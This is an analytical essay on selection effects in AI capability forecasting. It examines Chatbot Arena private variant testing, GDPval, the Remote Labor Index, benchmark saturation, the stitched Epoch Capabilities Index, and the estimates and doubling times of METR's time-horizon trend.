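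LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed under a policy public since March 2024.

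A rough calculation supports the operators' claim about luck. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. The best of 50 equal variants will score on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above the mean. The gap between the two identical copies was also ordinary noise. Their margins of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 points each. With errors that large, two equal models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Luck matters mainly in early ratings, where the same standard error would give the best of 27 equal variants a gain of about 22 points.

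*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note responding to the paper's simulation, adds a distinction that matters more for forecasting. A company that tests several variants may pick one that scored well by luck, or one that voters really do prefer. The note treats the second case as harmless, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. Because the preference is real, the advantage will remain after new votes come in. But it only shows that the model pleases Arena's voters, and a forecaster who treats the rating as a measure of general ability will read too much into it.

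Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that scores on Arena-style prompts can rise without similar gains on other tasks. They trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate set of prompts resembling those on the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result does not measure gains on the leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the win-rate figures, but it doesn't explain why other tasks benefited so little.

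Testing many variants doesn't necessarily distort a trend. If every company tests 20 variants every year, all the ratings are too high by a similar amount and the slope is right. The slope becomes too steep while the practice is spreading. At 3,000 votes, going from one variant to 27 would add a one-time gain of about 13 points from luck, plus whatever the company gains by tuning to the voters. LMArena said it would mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Forecasters can apply the same rule and wait for the later rating.

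Private testing also leaks information about fixed test sets. The organisers of the ARC-AGI-1 competitions reused the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Entrants can learn a little from each score about which changes help on those tasks, so some of the rise on the leaderboard may reflect adaptation to the test.

### Benchmarks that start from a list of work

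Benchmark designers have less freedom to pick favourable tasks if they start from a sampling frame. For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. From each sector it chose the occupations with the largest total pay, excluding mainly physical ones, which gave 44 occupations overall. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

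The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam, built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The index excludes physical work and projects that require continuing contact with the client. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent at launch acceptably completed 2.5% of 240 projects in 23 domains, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

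Neither benchmark samples work at random. GDPval's frame lists occupations, but the professionals chose which of their tasks to write up, and a test needs tasks that someone can describe fully in advance and hand over in one go. The Remote Labor Index covers work that clients already buy as separate projects. The frames protect against choosing only the fields where AI does well, but less against choosing the parts of each job that are easiest to package.

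Some benchmark designers reject sampling frames altogether. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) introduces a benchmark that covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, so a metric for frontier models should concentrate on the domains where those models will matter most.

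The designers chose domains where they expected AI to succeed. That is a reasonable way to compare the newest models and to forecast revenue in those industries, but using the results to forecast the economy as a whole is circular.

GDPval scores have risen faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam, even though GDPval has a frame. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), allow a fairer comparison between metrics that start at different levels. On that scale, GDPval rose by about 1.0 in three months, while Humanity's Last Exam took a year or more to rise by 2.3, from 8.0% to 46.9%.

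Scores on the Remote Labor Index started far lower, largely because its scoring is all-or-nothing. A project earns no credit unless the whole result is acceptable, whereas Epoch AI's test gives credit for each requirement met. A model could meet 65% of the requirements on every project and still complete none. The low starting scores are therefore weak evidence of how fast scores will rise, and all-or-nothing scores can jump when models fix the last few defects.

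The figures for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all date from 2025, and one metric has two readings while the other has only a starting point. They are enough to reject the assumption that a frame by itself makes a trend slow, but not to show whether frames matter on average. That would require the same models' scores on many metrics, with and without frames, over the same years and with similar scoring rules.

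### How many independent trends there are

When benchmarks share their flaws, a simple formula shows how much their agreement is worth. Suppose N slopes each have an error with the same variance, and any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the slopes then reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Twenty benchmarks with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is about 3.3. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a substantial correlation. Designers choose tasks just beyond the abilities of the same models and want answers that a computer can grade, and companies often train on similar tasks.

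Different benchmarks are also likely to omit the same abilities. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI benchmarks are heavily skewed towards abilities that AI has already mastered. It lists functions that go largely unmeasured, including lifelong learning, episodic memory and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). This can be true even if designers choose hard tasks, since a benchmark can include very hard questions about a kind of ability that models already have. If the paper is right, neither averaging existing benchmarks, however many there are, nor stitching them into an index will reveal the gap, because both methods can only combine what somebody measured.

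Adding a metric helps most when its designers made different choices from the designers of the metrics already in use. A forecaster who has five automatically graded coding benchmarks would learn more from one test of open-ended office work than from a sixth benchmark of the same kind.

### Questions to put to a benchmark

- Did the designers remove tasks that existing models could do, and if so, are those models' scores in the trend?
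- Do the first scores exceed what guessing or repeated attempts would produce?
- What share of the official answers do experts dispute?
- Can a computer grade the tasks, and does the target capability consist of similar work?
- Does the score give credit for partial success?
- How many versions did each provider test before publishing, and did the score hold up on fresh data?
- What list did the tasks come from, who chose among the items on it, and what did they leave out?
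- Which other benchmarks in the forecast share the same filters?

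## Following a trend after its benchmark is saturated or retired

A benchmark that passes these checks is still informative for only part of its life, and people tend to report its scores most while the scores are rising. The dates when published scores start and stop can change a trend's slope even when AI progress is steady.

### The same progress in different windows

Suppose a capability C grows by one unit a year and a benchmark's score s is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−C)). The score then rises at the rate s(1 − s) per year, which peaks at 25 percentage points a year when the score is 50%. The table shows the average gain over different parts of this curve.

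| Scores on record | Years covered | Average gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 98% | 7.8 | 12 |
| 20% to 80% | 2.8 | 22 |
| 2% to 20% | 2.5 | 7 |
| 80% to 98% | 2.5 | 7 |

Someone who plots a benchmark only from 20% to 80% sees almost twice the slope that someone who follows it from 2% to 98% sees. Extending the steeper line predicts a score of 98% within ten months, but reaching it will take two and a half years. A forecaster who extends the climb from 2% to 20% makes the opposite error, expecting to wait more than eight years for 80% when it is less than three years away.

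Replacing each benchmark as it saturates hides the flattening of its scores. Suppose a website charts a benchmark until it reaches 80%, then switches to a harder one that has just reached 20%. Its readers will see gains of 22 points a year for as long as progress continues. Benchmarks whose tasks are all of similar difficulty saturate sooner, so faster saturation from one benchmark to the next could reflect faster progress or a narrower range of difficulty.

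In this example, the log-odds of the score rise by exactly one a year throughout, so plotting them removes the effect of the window. But this only works if the ceiling is 100%. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong and the best possible score is 90%, steady progress looks like a sharp slowdown, with the log-odds rising by 0.86 as C goes from 0 to 1 but by only 0.24 as C goes from 3 to 4.

A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate from the scores themselves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to between seven and ten record-breaking scores on each of five benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best fit was a straight line, which must eventually pass 100%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best curve levelled off at 104%.

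### How many benchmarks have saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring, text-only tasks and a reasonably current leaderboard. They also added some highly cited benchmarks and a few others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60.

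They then gave each benchmark a saturation index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and n is the number of test questions. R is the gap between the two scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap, so S approaches 1 as the top models become impossible to tell apart. A standard error would normally divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. For example, if the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, R is 0.49 and S is 0.78.

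Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The count depends heavily on the use of √n. Using n instead would make R 4.9 in the example and S practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used n for the whole sample, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

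The paper's definition of saturation also requires scores to be near the benchmark's ceiling. The index doesn't test this separately, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. It can therefore be high when every leading model is stuck at a low score, which the researchers call stagnation. The two cases call for very different forecasts, because scores on a stagnant benchmark can still jump when a new technique arrives, as they did on ARC-AGI-1.

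The index was higher for older benchmarks and for those with fewer questions. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression with many properties, age and test-set size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the formula. Given scores of 92% and 90%, a test of 500 questions gets an index of 0.95 and a test of 100,000 gets 0.46.

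Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping test questions private, and they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to justify rejecting it. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturated share would run from about 7% to 93%. Their comparison of 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 with open-ended answers is more informative, and it also showed no meaningful difference. Benchmarks written by experts did resist saturation better than others of a similar age.

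The researchers acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent widely used benchmarks, and it omits at least 130 of the 190 that developers named. Some of those may have saturated too quickly to be reported five times, and others may be missing because models made no progress on them. The net effect on the overall share is unclear, but survivorship bias probably weakens the age trend, because an old benchmark enters the sample only if people still run current models on it. They have little reason to do that once those models all score about the same.

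### Stitching benchmarks into one scale

A forecaster who wants a trend several years long will often have to combine benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this with a stitched index based on one equation:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ[α_b × (C_m − D_b)]

Here σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope of the benchmark's curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The equation closely resembles the ones educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams, but it uses each benchmark's overall score instead of the answers to individual questions.

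Two benchmarks can be put on the same capability scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on it and model B scores 88%, which gives them capabilities of 1 and 2. On a new benchmark they score 12% and 27%, or log-odds of about −2 and −1, so the new benchmark must have a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. A newer model, X, scores 73% on the new benchmark and was never tested on the old one. Its capability must be 4, two units above B's.

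The link can be fragile when it relies on low scores. If A had scored 5% on the new benchmark instead of 12%, the same calculation would give that benchmark a slope of about 1.95 and a difficulty of 2.5. X's capability would then be about 3, and its lead over B would shrink from two units to one. The actual index depends less on any single score because it uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model. Even so, the researchers think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

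The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

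Even after stitching, the estimated trend depends on the starting date. On the paper's original scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) using data from 2023 onwards, but by 0.42 when the sparser results from earlier years are included. After three years, forecasts from the two slopes would differ by 0.39 units, which is more than eight months of progress at the faster rate.

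### Which selection effects remain

Stitching removes most of the effect of the window, so the steep middle of one benchmark's curve no longer determines how fast the whole trend appears to rise. When a benchmark nears its ceiling, the logistic curve accounts for the smaller gains, and harder benchmarks distinguish the best models. Stitching also lets researchers use results from retired benchmarks without assuming that a point on one benchmark represents the same improvement as a point on another.

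Combining benchmarks into one trend can't correct for benchmarks that nobody collected. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and adds older ones with scores reported by developers. To test how much the choice matters, the researchers dropped random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no small group of benchmarks drives the result. But every subset came from the same collection, so the test can't show how benchmarks outside it would change the slope.

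Filtering out the questions that existing models can answer also affects a stitched index, because it lowers the scores of the models that link the old benchmark to the new one. If such a filter had cut A's and B's scores on the new benchmark to 5% and 12%, X's 73% would have implied a capability of about 5.1 instead of 4.

Developers may also introduce bias by publishing scores selectively, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this. The researchers sorted benchmarks by whether any leading AI developer had ever publicly reported a score on them. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, comparing nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones. Both groups needed a common anchor, so the researchers repeated the comparison using each benchmark as the anchor in turn. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported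 benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

The gap was not statistically significant. Random divisions of the same benchmarks produced a gap at least as large about 22% of the time, on average. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect, and a true gap twice as large would not be surprising. The sorting was also rough, because a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it.

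As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, the gap distorts a trend only if it changes over time. If the 0.12 units applied only to the newest models in a record two and a half years long, the slope would be too high by about 0.05 units a year, roughly a tenth of the total. It would be too low by the same amount if only the oldest models benefited. The latter is plausible for the public index, because its older benchmarks rely on developers' own reports, while many of the newer results come from Epoch AI's tests and independent leaderboards.

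### Whether the scale has a unit

A forecaster who claims that progress is accelerating has to assume that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI describes its index as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope should indicate faster or slower progress.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the equal steps come from the choice of equation. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise in score from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Benchmark results can confirm those values only if all benchmarks have the same curve shape, apart from position and steepness. Lewis sees no good reason why tests of chess, science and coding should share one shape. If the shapes can differ, the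 data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

The index's developers tried one alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%. This is reassuring about the fit but doesn't answer the objection, because the data don't distinguish between the two shapes. Lewis accepts that switching between common curves would leave the overall picture much the same. He is more concerned about using different shapes for different benchmarks, which this comparison didn't test.

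The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. The researchers found that each additional unit on the index corresponds to about a 40-fold increase in METR's time horizon, so linear growth on the index is exponential growth in time horizon. The choice of scale also affects forecast dates. Suppose capability C has risen from 1 to 2 in two years and the target is 3. A linear extrapolation of C reaches the target in two more years, while a linear extrapolation of e^C takes about five and a half. A forecaster can check which scale made the past trend straighter, although a short, noisy record may not settle the question.

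Sudden changes in pace depend less on the choice of scale. If capability C grows at rate g until some date and at 2g afterwards, then on any smooth rescaling f(C) the growth rate is f′(C) × g just before that date and f′(C) × 2g just after it, so it still doubles. A smooth rescaling can gradually bend a straight line, but it can't create or remove a sharp break.

A break in a trend can still be false if the measure changed at the same time. The index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Lewis points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared around then. The new reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were built to improve at these skills. The index may have accelerated partly because it began to measure more of what was improving fastest. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep,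 on average, as those of earlier benchmarks.

He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, though the slope α_b should account for that. The older, easier ones may also look flat because most models tested on them scored near the ceiling. A more informative test would be to score each model using only benchmarks released before it and see whether the break remains. Until someone does that, the acceleration is weaker evidence of a lasting change of pace than it appears to be on the chart.

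One way to avoid an invented unit is to use a metric that directly estimates a real-world quantity, such as time horizons or how much faster people work with AI. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* objects less to these metrics. Lewis replies that a unit of time is not necessarily a unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so if minutes measured capability, one update would have added more than all previous AI research combined. This is a fair objection to reading capability directly from either chart. It matters less for forecasting the metric itself, which only requires a scale on which past trends have predicted later results.

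### Whether one number is enough

A stitched index also assumes that a single number can describe a model, but some models' scores on individual benchmarks don't fit that assumption. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If developers have begun to specialise, an index could rise steadily while progress on the target capability slows.

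Krakauer examined whether models have become more specialised, using scores on 14 benchmarks from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If one combination accounts for nearly all of it, models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. Psychologists call the equivalent pattern in human test scores general intelligence, or g.

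Only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation among these models, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, the share fell to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks were still positive. There is therefore a strong general factor even when models are compared with others of their own time.

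Krakauer also found that the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months, with seven models in each group. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it fell from 92% to 80%, and then to 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. He attributes the decline to real divergence, as developers adopted different designs and began to specialise in reasoning or coding.

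Saturation could produce a similar decline without any specialisation. As models approach a benchmark's ceiling, the differences between them shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining variation. Suppose five benchmarks all measure the same ability, each with a noise variance of 1. If ability varies between models with a variance of 9, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation. If the variance in ability falls to 2.5, that share falls to 77%, the same decline Krakauer found between the two periods. The exact match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that shrinking differences between models could account for the whole decline.

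The evidence for a second factor is also weak. Krakauer compared the results with those from randomly shuffled scores, and a second component did not stand out from chance in any of the seven groups he tested. He couldn't run this check on models from late 2024 onwards, because only four had the complete set of scores the analysis needs. The number is small because developers often stop reporting older benchmarks for new models.

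A single index summarizes broad progress over several years reasonably well when shared improvement is much larger than the differences between models. It is riskier to use for forecasting one skill. Someone forecasting coding ability, for example, can check whether recent models have scored above or below the index's predictions on coding benchmarks, and whether that gap has been growing.

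## A worked case: the time-horizon trend and the dates drawn from it

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in human working time rather than an invented unit, and several prominent AI timelines rely on it. METR also publishes its methods in unusual detail, so an outsider can see where most of the selection happens.

### From human times to a trend line

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 66 are very short tasks called SWAA, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* explains that task length is a sensible measure of difficulty because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step.

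METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, then uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. For example, successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

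chance of success = σ[β × (log h − log t)]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. To get a confidence interval, it refits the curve on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks METR built, but not for the difference between METR's kind of task and other work.

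A 50% horizon also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster interested in capabilities like those needed for the tasks it always failed would learn little from the average.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, this exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one.

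### The estimates up to late 2026

A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon therefore doubled about 10.6 times in the six years between the releases, or once every 6.8 months, which matches the seven months METR reported.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite, and METR then put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements again on November 20. According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

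The uncertainty grew along with the horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal gives no interval for GPT-6 Astra.

Intervals widen when a suite runs out of tasks that the best models fail. The January suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and from May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but their human completion times are mostly estimates. So METR can still tell that the best models have improved, but has a much weaker basis for saying by how much.

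Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, had already raised this problem about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Most of the longer tasks had no measured human time, so a consistent error in researchers' estimates would distort the recent slope. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. If the estimates made the latest horizon twice as long as it should be, and the horizon a year earlier was right, the true figure would be 2.3 doublings a year, or one every 5.1 months.

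The choice of which models to report could bias the slope the other way. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR considers its estimate reliable. By mid-2026, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity. But a rule against publishing unreliable estimates would exclude the strongest models first, since their horizons are closest to the limit of what the task suite can measure, making progress look slower.

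### How much the analysis choices matter

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR then tried a range of other reasonable choices, concentrating on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite.

Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. A logistic curve assigns an extremely low probability to failure on a trivial task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler slope crosses 50% at a longer task length. Across the reasonable curves that METR tried, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80%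 horizon by a factor of two.

Removing the public tasks had a larger effect. The statements and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks were available online, so developers could have trained on them. Without these tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time.

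Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that a few tasks strongly affected the result because Opus 4.6 is especially good at the kind of optimisation problem in RE-Bench. If this plausible explanation is right, a handful of tasks of one type added about 0.7 doublings to the leading model's horizon, or about three months of progress at four months a doubling.

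The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than they appear, for the same reason that the steepest of 20 slopes is usually less steep than it looks. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, although METR says it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

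Survivorship bias in the human task times works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful attempts and counts people who ran out of time after eight hours as failures, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had declined to do this because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

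None of ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, even though a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

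A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizon growth would therefore have overstated the best models' improvement while they were crossing that range. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in early 2025, so the flat region can't explain the fast growth since then.

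### Whether the tasks resemble the work

In January 2026, METR acknowledged that building tasks just beyond the reach of current models may introduce selection bias. A time horizon is less exposed to this than an ordinary benchmark score, because the fit accounts for each task's length. METR's eight-hour tasks could still be easier or harder for AI than other eight-hour tasks, which would change the horizon. The doubling time would stay the same if that difference were equal at every length, but not if METR chose the longer tasks differently from the shorter ones.

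Critics mostly argue that the tasks are too tidy. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, disputes a popular reading of the chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. The horizon also describes what a newcomer could do in the given time, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. METR's follow-up work found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

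This reply concedes most of the criticism of the time horizon's level. It leaves open whether AI improves as quickly on messy work as on cleaner tasks, which matters more for a forecast several years ahead.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style time horizons do not carry over to real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-style horizons he derived from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

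Part of the gap could come from tasks that no model could complete, as Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, for instance because the instructions omit something essential. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 0.6, this would make the measured 80% horizon about ten times shorter. The messiness of real work could easily account for the remaining factor of three or four.

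A constant share of impossible tasks would not slow the growth of the horizon, however, so it can't explain why the gap widened. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would be a selection effect in the internal data. Naam's comparison also covers only a few months and depends on converting index scores into hours. It is good evidence that METR's horizon overstates what AI can reliably do inside these companies, but weaker evidence about the long-run slope.

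METR has most recently responded by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR to use in its research, and staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use. But Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had rated "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time, but the limited evidence shows improvement from a low level.

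The method may not work at all on at least one set of software tasks, the paid freelance jobs in the SWE-Lancer benchmark. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, so METR would have expected models to fail more often on expensive jobs. METR says it still does not know why they didn't.

### Other kinds of work

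METR compared time horizons across several domains in 2025 and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software. Those for visual computer use were much shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The horizon for self-driving was among the slower to grow. Horizons for physical work can be even shorter. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

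The comparison is some evidence against the claim that METR picked an unusually fast domain, but the domains were not a random sample of work. Computing a time horizon requires tasks with a known human completion time and a clear rule for success. Domains where somebody has already collected such tasks are likely to be the ones where AI is easiest to train and test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises a similar concern about the recent speed-up. The three metrics on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have pushed for improvement and a computer can check the answers. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on it, too little to detect a change reliably. The four-month doubling time is therefore a weaker basis than the seven-month one for forecasts in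 other domains.

### From a slope to a date

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. The forecast time to reach a one-month horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, log₂(167/h), where h is the starting horizon in hours. The table applies this formula to starting horizons of one hour, 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) and 40 hours (a working week).

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each | Years at 12 months each |
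|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Choosing a doubling time of twelve months instead of four moves the forecast date by nearly five years when extrapolating from a one-hour horizon, but by less than a year and a half from 40 hours. As the latest measurement gets closer to the target, the date depends less on the doubling time and more on the measurement itself. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours rather than 40, a forecast with a four-month doubling time moves four months later.

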